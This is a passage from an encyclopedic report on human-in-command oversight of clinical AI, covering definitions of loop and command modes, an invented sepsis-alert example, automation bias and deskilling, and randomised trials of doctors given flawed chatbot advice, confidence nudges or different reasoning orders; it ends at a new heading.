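# Human-in-command design for clinical AI

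## What "human in command" means, and how it differs from human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop

Human-in-command is a principle for designing and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including those that hospitals and clinics use to read scans, warn that a patient is getting worse, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. People decide whether, when and how to use an AI system in care, and they keep the authority to overrule or stop it. Two more familiar terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, are narrower. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, usually by approving or changing each output. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and a person who helped design it monitors it as it runs.

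A doctor who must click "accept" or "reject" on each of a program's suggestions is in the loop. But if the program came bundled with the hospital's records software, nobody on the staff can adjust it, and the doctor may not turn it off, then nobody at the hospital is in command. A hospital can also be in command with no human in the loop. For example, it might test a program on its own patients, confine it to two wards and let it run there without anyone approving its outputs. The hospital remains in command as long as its staff can overrule the program and shut it down.

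### Where the term comes from

The phrase came into European AI policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, trade unions and civil-society groups. The committee wrote its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on its own initiative. Members adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish version in the EU's Official Journal, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the committee's Workers' Group, drafted the opinion and spoke for it as rapporteur.

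In the EESC's press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller asked first that machines remain machines, with people in control of them at all times. Beyond this technical control, she wanted people to be in command of "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, including which tasks to hand over. She argued, for example, that it was up to people whether they wanted AI to give care or make medical decisions. Her demand allows an AI to make medical decisions, provided that people have made a real choice to let it and could have chosen otherwise.

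The committee repeated the demand almost word for word in a January 2019 position paper (EESC, 2019). The European Commission had already announced an expert group on AI in March 2018, and EU Reporter quoted Muller as saying that the announcement fully met the requests in the 2017 opinion.

### The three definitions of 2019

That expert group wrote the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which set seven requirements for AI systems. The first is human agency and oversight, and the guidelines name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to it. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an academic handbook entry by Pratesi and Siebert, uses the group's wording.

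In that text, human-in-the-loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the experts said "is neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it "in any particular situation". This can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting "levels of human discretion during the use of the system", or ensuring that a person can override its decisions.

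Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe how a system operates: whether a person stands between each output and its effect, or watches from outside. Human-in-command concerns the use of the system, and includes the power to set levels of human discretion, which means choosing between the other two. A hospital in command of a tool can require a doctor's approval for each output, let the tool run under supervision, or do one on weekdays and the other at night. This difference is easy to miss because the guidelines join the three terms with "or" and call for more testing and stricter governance when a person can exercise less oversight, which to some extent suggests a scale of increasing human involvement.

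Chen makes the same correction for healthcare in *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, an article for a nonprofit that teaches biomedical professionals about AI. Chen calls the hierarchy a misunderstanding and places command with the organisation, whose governing body decides whether, where and under what constraints a system runs, and can suspend or end its use. The other two modes work under that authority. Chen wants this layer because serious harm can come from a bad decision to deploy, for instance when nobody has checked that a tool works on all the populations a hospital serves. A clinician who reviews outputs one at a time would struggle to notice such a fault, because it may show only across hundreds of patients.

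### Rival usages

Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023) use the term differently in *Human agency and oversight*, a white paper from the inspection company SGS and the Austrian research centre Know-Center. They treat human-in-command as another name for human autonomy, in which a person takes an active part in every decision and starts every operation, so the workload is very high. Their examples are a calculator, a translation app and a spelling checker. They put human-in-command at one end of a scale of automation that runs through human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop to human-out-of-the-loop, where the machine operates without human involvement. On this scale, a person in command does more of the work than a person in the loop. However, they also describe command as supervising a system's operation and "its deployment status", which is much closer to the 2019 sense, and they concede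 that the field's terms are vague and that researchers have used them inconsistently.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human-in-command as people holding ultimate authority over AI systems, even autonomous ones. Later, the paper matches oversight to risk, with human-in-command for the highest risks, human-in-the-loop for medium ones and human-on-the-loop for low ones. But its examples of the first two are hard to distinguish except by what is at stake. In the human-in-command example, a researcher in a clinical trial reviews an AI's safety predictions and approves, changes or rejects each one. In the human-in-the-loop example, a researcher reviews an AI's choice of trial participants and confirms it. The paper's bank-loan example combines the two kinds of oversight, since the loan officer decides each case and also "actively controls when and how AI is deployed".

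Kandikatla and Radeljić place an automated appointment scheduler under human-on-the-loop, because a wrong booking rarely injures anyone. That is a sensible way to run a scheduler, but someone still has to decide whether the clinic should have one, and be able to withdraw it if, for example, it keeps sending the same group of patients to the back of the queue. If human-in-command applies only to high-risk tools, no one has that authority over the scheduler.

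Muller also shifted the emphasis later. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports her proposal that people should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine might make other decisions, provided that a human could explain its reasons, and this requirement was why someone had to be "in command". Her proposal makes explicit a condition that the 2017 slogan left implicit, that authority over a system is of little use to people who cannot understand what it is doing.

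In the rest of this report, human-in-command means what Muller meant by it in 2017 and the expert group in 2019: people decide whether, when and how an AI system is used, including not at all, and can overrule it. This is the original meaning, and it is also useful in practice because it separates control over the system's use from approval of each output. The two can vary independently, and a single scale of human involvement hides the case that matters most in clinical work, where a doctor or nurse approves every output but has no control over the system's use.

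This definition does not settle who the "people" are. Chen takes them to be the organisation. The 2019 wording refers to "any particular situation", so it also covers a nurse or doctor, who may judge that a tool is wrong for their patient. A hospital can hold command as an organisation but deny it to clinicians, by buying a tool after careful testing and then disciplining staff who ignore it.

### An invented example: one sepsis alert, three arrangements

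Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delay in treating it can kill. Suppose a hospital has software that reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results every hour and turns them into a risk score from 0 to 100. It raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose also that 1,000 patients pass through the wards in a month and 50 of them develop sepsis. With the threshold at 60, the software flags 200 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. Four alerts in five are false, and 10 patients with sepsis get no alert. With the threshold at 75, it flags 90 patients, of whom 30 have sepsis, and misses 20. Raising the threshold spares the staff 100 false alarms a month but leaves 10 more patients with sepsis unflagged. Choosing between the thresholds is a judgement that depends on how many patients the nurses can examine properly, how much harm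 needless antibiotics do and how good the staff are at spotting sepsis without help.

The table shows who does what under each arrangement. In the first two, the hospital oversees outputs or operation but is not in command.

| | In the loop, without command | On the loop, without command | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tool and its threshold? | The supplier, which shipped the alert with the records software and fixed it at 60 | The supplier, which fixed it at 60 after a hospital nurse advised on the design | A committee of ward doctors and nurses, after a test on the hospital's own past patients |
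| Who acts on an alert? | A ward doctor, who accepts or rejects the antibiotics that the software proposes | The software, which orders blood tests and pages the emergency team | A ward doctor decides on antibiotics; the software orders blood tests |
| Who watches the error rates? | Nobody in the hospital | The same nurse, on a dashboard | The committee, every month, counting missed cases as well as false alarms |
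| Who can switch it off? | Only the supplier | The nurse can halt a faulty run; only the supplier can withdraw the tool | The senior nurse on a ward, for that ward; the committee, for the hospital |

The doctor in the first column has the most control over individual alerts but none over the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. The 10 missed patients never appear on that doctor's screen because they didn't trigger an alert. The nurse in the second column can see a problem developing, if the dashboard shows it, and can stop a run of bad orders. But a nurse who concludes that 60 is the wrong threshold for this hospital can only write to the supplier.

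In the third column, the committee has put antibiotics under a human-in-the-loop arrangement and blood tests under a human-on-the-loop one, because a needless blood test does less harm than a needless course of drugs. The committee might keep the alert off the maternity ward if its test showed that the strain of labour kept triggering it. To count missed cases, the committee has to check the records of every patient who had sepsis, including those the software never flagged. This is tedious, but a hospital that skips it won't have the information it needs to set the threshold well, even though it still has the formal power to change it.

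### Augmentation and replacement

Doctors' organisations usually ask instead whether AI improves what clinicians can do (augments them) or replaces them.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, says in its policy paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) that AI should "complement and not supplant" the reasoning and decisions of physicians and other clinicians. The paper prefers the term "augmented" intelligence for tools that bear on clinical decisions. The college announced a second paper, on ethics, in a release of 31 August (ACP, 2026). One of that paper's four position statements, which RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) prints in full, holds that the use of AI in medical decisions "should respect and promote — not replace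 — physician-independent clinical judgment". According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), a digest for clinicians, the second paper accepts autonomous AI as a rare exception for simple, low-risk decisions, always with a way to bring in a clinician.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body of US doctors, sounds stricter. According to its announcement, delegates at its 2026 annual meeting adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", and call for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. Some of the firmest language opposes substituting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI for a physician's review when a health plan decides what to cover. The AMA's earlier record is more accommodating. *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, an older article Robeznieks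 wrote for the association, explains why it too prefers the word "augmented", and describes IDx-DR, a device that diagnoses diabetic eye disease in a primary-care clinic with no specialist reviewing the result. US regulators had cleared the device, and AMA policy at the time required developers of such autonomous systems to accept liability for the systems' failures.

Whether IDx-DR augments or replaces clinicians also depends on whose job is considered. It augments the family doctor, whose clinic can now offer a test it could not perform before, but replaces the eye specialist who would have read the image. Both organisations speak for physicians, who have their own standing and income to protect as well as their patients. Defending "physician judgment" is narrower than defending the judgement of everyone who gives care, including nurses and counsellors.

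Command and augmentation can each exist without the other. A hospital in command may decide, after a fair test, to let a machine take over a task completely. Head office may also impose a tool that only advises, with no one on the wards able to refuse it. Both command and augmentation depend on clinicians who can still judge for themselves.

### Why a power to overrule is not enough

Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy on the case warrants. In the invented hospital, four in five patients flagged at a threshold of 60 do not have sepsis, so a doctor who starts antibiotics after every alert without examining the patient is over-relying on the software. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) uses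 the two terms interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them because over-reliance is a pattern of behaviour and automation bias is only one of its causes. A doctor with forty patients and too little time to check each alert may over-rely on the software without trusting it.

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, the clinician abandons a correct judgement because the system gives wrong advice. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. Greengrass warns that clinicians must not treat a missing alert as evidence that the disease is absent. The right to overrule the system offers some protection against errors of commission but almost none against errors of omission, because there is no output to overrule. The only safeguard against errors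 of omission is a clinician who keeps looking for sepsis in patients the software has not flagged.

Even when there is an output to question, someone has to question it. Chen points out that a clinician who is overloaded, poorly informed or too deferential may add little protection even when the rules require approval, and that approval then becomes rubber-stamping. According to Greengrass, people who trust a system often hand over part of the work, such as recalling facts or ranking possible diagnoses, which need not do harm by itself. The danger comes when they also stop asking whether the reasoning is good enough and whether it fits this patient. An override button doesn't help a clinician who has stopped asking these questions. An explanation from the AI may not help much either, because it is another output to check and can be fluent but wrong.

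Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the policy scholar Ben Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green would shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Kandikatla and Radeljić also repeat a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for its failure. Both objections count against relying on a human in the loop alone. They are weaker against human-in-command, which already requires the institution to test, limit and withdraw its tools. But a hospital that adopted human-in-command only in its written policies could just as easily use its doctors' signatures to shield itself from blame.

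The remaining two terms concern what happens over months and years. Deskilling is when a clinician loses an ability through lack of practice. Never-skilling is when a trainee fails to acquire an ability because AI did the work from the start. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, describes a closely related problem called "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees who keep getting answers from AI miss the hard cases that would have taught them to decide alone. *AI In Dental Education* adds mis-skilling, in which people learn faulty reasoning by accepting wrong output uncritically. Over-reliance can lead to deskilling, but so can relying on a tool that is nearly always right, because the clinician loses practice even when each decision to accept the output is sound.

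Much of the writing on how fast and how often deskilling happens is argument rather than evidence. Monteith and colleagues present no new data and report disagreement about whether, and how much, reliance on technology contributes to deskilling. They expect less experienced doctors to be the most exposed, because they are more likely to accept a machine's decision without question and have done less of the work unaided. Greengrass proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the thinking clinicians still do alongside AI is linked to their later ability to work without it.

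If deskilling does happen, it weakens human command. The ACP's 2026 paper treats it as an ethical problem as well as an educational one because, as epocrates summarises it, patients come to harm when the system errs and the physician can no longer catch the error. Deskilling also weakens the power to switch a system off. The nurse and the committee in the sepsis example can use that power only if the wards can find sepsis without the software. Otherwise they will leave a faulty tool running, because switching it off is more dangerous. Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024) reports the ACP's earlier position that physicians must remain able to make appropriate decisions independently in case AI support becomes unavailable. A hospital does not know whether it could do without the tool unless it has measured unaided performance,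 which is how well clinicians do the task with the AI switched off.

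## Doctors given wrong chatbot advice: three trials in Pakistan

A doctor who is free to ignore an AI's advice still has to notice when the advice is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, has led three randomised trials that bear on how well doctors do this. Each trial used a version of ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers. All the doctors took a course on using such tools and checking their output before working on written cases.

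The access trial compared doctors who had the chatbot with doctors who did not. In the planted-error trial, all the doctors could read the chatbot's advice, but the researchers put mistakes into one group's copy. In the nudge trial, all the doctors received some wrong advice, and one group also saw a signal of how much to trust it.

### What access to the chatbot added

The access trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 licensed physicians, of whom 58 finished. Each had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, or short case histories. One group could use GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model current at the time, as well as its usual resources. The other group could not use a language model but could use anything else, such as the PubMed database of medical papers or Google without its AI Overviews, according to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *The Impact of Large Language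 Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

The main measure was a diagnostic reasoning score, described in the trial's registered plan, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025). For each case, a doctor names three leading diagnoses, lists findings for and against each, picks the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps. Graders award points for each part without knowing which group the doctor was in, and the total is converted to a percentage. A doctor can therefore score fairly well with the wrong final diagnosis.

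*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups spent about ten minutes on a case, so the chatbot saved no measurable time.

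GPT-4o working alone outscored the doctors who were using it by an average of 11.5 points (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5), so the doctors did not get its full benefit. However, according to LUMS, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who knew when to overrule GPT-4o could therefore have outscored it.

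An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomised 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 and found almost no benefit. According to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone reached 92%. Both groups in the Lahore trial had taken a training course, so the 27.5-point difference between them measures the effect of access to GPT-4o on trained doctors, not the effect of training. Qazi's talk abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, nevertheless attributes the difference to an "AI literacy intervention". The Lahore doctors without the chatbot also scored far lower than their American counterparts, so they had much more room to improve.

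### What the planted errors cost

In the summer of 2025, the team recruited 44 physicians for the planted-error trial. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes, each with advice from GPT-4o that they could read or ignore. Half the doctors had error-free advice, while the other half had advice into which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six cases. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the advice.

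The table gives the results from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Simple subtraction gives smaller gaps, of 11.6 and 14.4 points, so part of each headline figure depends on the statistical adjustment.

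The 14-point drop is relative to doctors who had error-free advice from the same chatbot. Both groups had AI assistance, and the trial had no group without it, so the researchers measured the effect of errors in the advice. The abstract of Qazi's own talk wrongly gives the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians". AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, wrongly calls it a reduction "from AI exposure" and refers to the doctors with flawed advice as the AI-assisted group. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot at all would also need to know how doctors do without it.

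Unaided doctors' 43% score in the access trial cannot fill this gap, because the team scored the two trials differently. The best choice of top diagnosis earned 2 points in the access trial's plan. In the planted-error trial it earned 18, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. If a doctor lists one finding for and one against each diagnosis, that choice accounts for 2 of 23 available points under the old weights and 18 of 30 under the new ones. The planted-error trial's plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) still has the old weights. The heavier weight makes the score more sensitive to a misleading diagnosis, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the share of correct top diagnoses also fell, and that measure does not depend on the weights.

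The average also understates the loss on the flawed cases, because half of the cases in the affected group came with sound advice. If the doctors handled those as well as the comparison group did, they lost about 28 points on each of the other three cases. If they also ignored the advice in three cases out of ten and lost nothing there, the loss was about 40 points where they read a wrong suggestion. The published averages cannot confirm either assumption.

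Wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Wrong advice may also have made the Lahore doctors less accurate, but the size of any such effect is unknown.

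In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a compatible result from a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates regardless of the perceived source.

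### How to measure over-reliance

An adoption rate alone cannot show whether doctors rely on an AI too much. A doctor who follows 95% of its suggestions is doing well if the rejected 5% are the only wrong ones, but is relying on it too much if only 70% are right. An evaluation therefore has to at least separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians and when it is not.

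Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the clinician's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *r* the clinician's accuracy on cases where it is wrong. The accuracy of the clinician and AI together is then

team accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose the AI is right about 90% of patients (*a* = 0.90), and the clinician keeps 95% of its right answers (*c* = 0.95) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.40). Out of 1,000 patients, the AI is right about 900, and the clinician keeps 855 of those answers and changes 45 to wrong ones. The AI is wrong about the other 100, and the clinician corrects 40. The team is therefore right about 895 patients, or 0.895, slightly below the 0.90 the AI achieves alone.

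To be more accurate than the AI alone, the clinician must correct more of its wrong answers than they replace right answers with wrong ones. Here that means correcting more than 45 of the 100 wrong answers, so *r* must exceed 0.45. In general, *r* must exceed *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. With *c* still at 0.95, *r* must exceed 0.20 if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time. In the second case, the clinician would have to be right at least as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

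A team that performs worse than the AI alone may still perform far better than the clinician alone. The formula also counts every patient equally, so a clinician who catches 40 heart attacks the AI missed but gets 45 trivial diagnoses wrong that the AI had right scores worse than the AI alone. A hospital would want to weight errors by harm before concluding that a doctor's review adds nothing.

A low *r* may also partly reflect hard cases rather than over-reliance, because the cases an AI gets wrong may be hard for everyone. Giving other clinicians the same cases without the AI would show how much each contributes. If they got 55% right and *r* was 0.40, then of the 60 wrong answers in every 100, the wrong advice caused 15 and the other 45 would have happened anyway. The planted-error trial lacks this comparison.

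That trial allows a rough estimate of *r*. Doctors with error-free advice chose the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, so *c* can be taken as 0.905. The other group averaged 76.1% with half its advice wrong, which implies an *r* of about 0.62, or about 0.54 using the adjusted difference. With those values, the team would beat the AI alone if the AI's accuracy were below roughly 85%. The estimate includes doctors who never looked at the advice, and it assumes that both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was error-free.

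Experience raises *r*, at least among radiologists. Sánchez summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so *a* is 0.70. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the published figures.

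| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (*c*) | Correct when it was wrong (*r*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, and only by a point. The three groups differed little when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct AI suggestions would hardly be able to tell novices from experts.

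### A traffic light on the advice

After finding that trained doctors still followed bad advice, the Lahore team tried changing what the doctors saw on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of nudges, which are changes in how a choice appears that leave all the options open. The team randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both groups worked through six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors on three of the cases.

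According to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences, when a doctor in the nudge group opened the advice, the top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The advice on the case appeared below, with a coloured signal. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the mean rating determined the colour. The signal was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's baseline accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. Even a green signal carried a standard safety warning.

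If the baseline were 90%, the doctor would see red for ratings of 95, 85 and 75, which average 85, and orange for ratings of 98, 95 and 92, which average 95.

The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw the advice alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is reasonable evidence that the nudge helped, but the true benefit could be slight or quite large. The trial can't show how much of the loss from wrong advice remained, because it had no group with error-free advice. The 14-point loss in the planted-error trial can't fill that gap, because that trial used an older model.

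The average over six cases also does not show how the nudge worked. Doctors may have rejected more of the wrong advice, which would raise *r*, or accepted more of the sound advice, which would raise *c*. The same doctors saw both the accuracy figure and the colours, so the trial cannot separate their effects. One of the team's registered aims was to compare the nudge's effect across signal colours, the analysis that matters most for safety.

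A signal can mistakenly stay green or orange when the advice is bad, or turn red when it is good. Among the 1,000 patients considered earlier, doctors without a signal got 895 right. Suppose the signal turns red for 70 of the AI's 100 wrong answers and for 100 of its 900 right ones. Doctors correct 60% of the wrong answers marked red but only 20% of the others, because the absence of red reassures them, so they correct 48 in total. Suppose they also keep 96% of the right answers not marked red and 86% of those that are, or 854 in total. They then get 902 patients right, slightly more than the AI's 900 alone.

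Suppose the signal catches only 40 of the 100 wrong answers and nothing else changes. The doctors then rescue 36 patients instead of 48, and the total falls to 890, which is lower than it would be with no signal. These numbers are invented, but the assumption that doctors are less careful when no warning appears has some support. The British screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

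The signal may well do worse in a hospital than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and a language model rating that advice may easily detect them because the altered text differs from what it would have produced. When a model produces an error unaided, other models trained on similar text may make the same error and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters was also GPT-5.1, which was in effect rating its own advice. And the colour rule compares the confidence that models state with the accuracy that researchers have measured, so red will hardly ever appear if the models are habitually overconfident.

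### From six written cases to a ward

A great advantage of written cases with planted errors is that the researchers know the right answer. On a ward, it can take weeks to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and sometimes nobody ever does, so it is hard to count how often doctors follow bad advice. It would also be unethical to plant errors in the care of real patients. Because every participant sees the same case with the same error, the difference between groups is due to the error rather than the mix of patients.

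The trials don't show how often chatbots will mislead doctors in practice. Half the advice in the flawed group was wrong, and a doctor who catches one mistake may read the next suggestion more warily. On a ward where the AI is wrong once in twenty cases, doctors may stop looking for mistakes, and *r* could be lower than in Lahore. It could also be higher, because a doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, ask a colleague or wait for a test result. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, reports similar limitations. Its web-based cases capture the risk in a decision poorly and leave out clinicians' discussions of a patient.

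*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text or structured tasks. The nudge trial was more static than most, because the team generated ChatGPT's advice in advance and doctors could not question it. In ordinary use, a doctor can ask the chatbot why it ruled something out. The answer might expose the error or justify it persuasively, and the Lahore trials provide no evidence on which is more common.

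Conditions on a ward also differ from a quiet 75-minute session. The team's registry entries list time pressure, fatigue on long shifts and financial incentives for speed as likely causes of automation bias, but the trials did not vary any of these. The samples were small, with 44 and 72 doctors from a single country and six cases per trial. The trials establish that capable, trained doctors who have a choice will follow wrong advice often enough to matter. A hospital that wants a figure for its own wards has to test its own staff on cases whose answers it knows, including some that the AI gets wrong.

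### Why training and a right to refuse were not enough

AI-Rx concludes from the planted-error trial that automation bias is "a neurobiology problem" rather than an education problem. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it included no neurological measurements and, as Sánchez points out, no untrained comparison group. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the harm but may have reduced it, perhaps by a lot. To find out, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors and then give both halves the same flawed advice.

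The right to refuse failed for a different reason. The doctors could ignore any suggestion without penalty, and some never opened the advice, but a doctor needs grounds to doubt a particular suggestion before refusing it. Sánchez offers a plausible but untested explanation of why such grounds are hard to find. A clinician can check a spot that an AI marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. A doctor who had already settled on a diagnosis could at least compare the advice with it, but the trials let doctors decide whether to form their own diagnosis before reading the advice.

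In human-in-command terms, these doctors had full control over each output but knew very little about the tool. Someone who sees six cases cannot work out how often an AI is wrong, or on which kinds of patient. The nudge supplied a little of that knowledge, which had to come from people who had tested the model on many more cases than any one doctor sees.

Those people also gain influence over the doctors. If the baseline in the earlier example were 80% instead of 90%, the advice with a mean rating of 85 would turn from red to orange, and a doctor would probably check it less closely. Setting the baseline is therefore the same kind of decision as setting the threshold for a sepsis alert, and a hospital that leaves it to the supplier gives up some of its command over the tool.

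## Who reasons first, the clinician or the AI

In the Lahore trials, doctors could read the chatbot's advice before forming their own view. A hospital can let the AI answer first, which gives the clinician more ideas to work with, or hold back the AI's answer until the clinician has written one down. People who see an opinion before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Having the clinician answer first should protect against this, but it may take longer, and a clinician who has committed to an answer may be slow to give it up when the AI has a better one.

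### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The doctors took part in the winter of 2024–25, and each had an hour for up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long set of standing instructions, without retraining the model.

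For the 43 doctors who got the AI's view second, each case went as follows:

1. The doctor read the case and wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. PubMed, Google and other ordinary resources were allowed.
2. The doctor pasted the case and these answers into the system.
3. The system produced its own analysis, with five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. Its instructions were to do this before considering the doctor's answers.
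4. The system then wrote a synthesis, a table that marked each diagnosis as the doctor's, the AI's or both, and criticised each one in a line or two.
5. The doctor could question the system, and then kept or revised the original answers.

The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. They could ask for the synthesis afterwards.

The trial had no separate group without AI, so as a baseline the researchers graded what the second-opinion group had written in step 1. To assess the AI alone, they graded 30 of the analyses it had produced for the other group.

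| | Mean score | Adjusted gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's view | 75% | – |
| AI's view second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI's view first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The AI alone had a median score of 89.5%, which the paper's abstract gives as 90%. On either figure, its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

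The baseline has two weaknesses. Doctors in the second-opinion group looked at every case twice, and a second look might have raised their scores a little even without an AI. They also knew they would see the AI's opinion, so they may have put less effort into their first answers. The second weakness is probably minor, because doctors without AI scored a median of 74% in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, which used the same cases and marking scheme.

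Overall, the AI-first group scored 3 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly but carry only 4 of the 19 marks for a case. This 8.9-point difference is one of several secondary comparisons in a study that the researchers call exploratory, so it supports running a larger trial but not having hospitals put the AI first.

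Doctors who answered before consulting the AI took only a little longer. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. All six were in the second-opinion group, about one in seven of its doctors, and they broke the procedure at some point even with a facilitator on hand. Their departures included pasting in the case without their own answers.

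After doctors saw the AI's second opinion, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Yet at least 96% of the doctors in each group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

### When the AI anchors on the doctor

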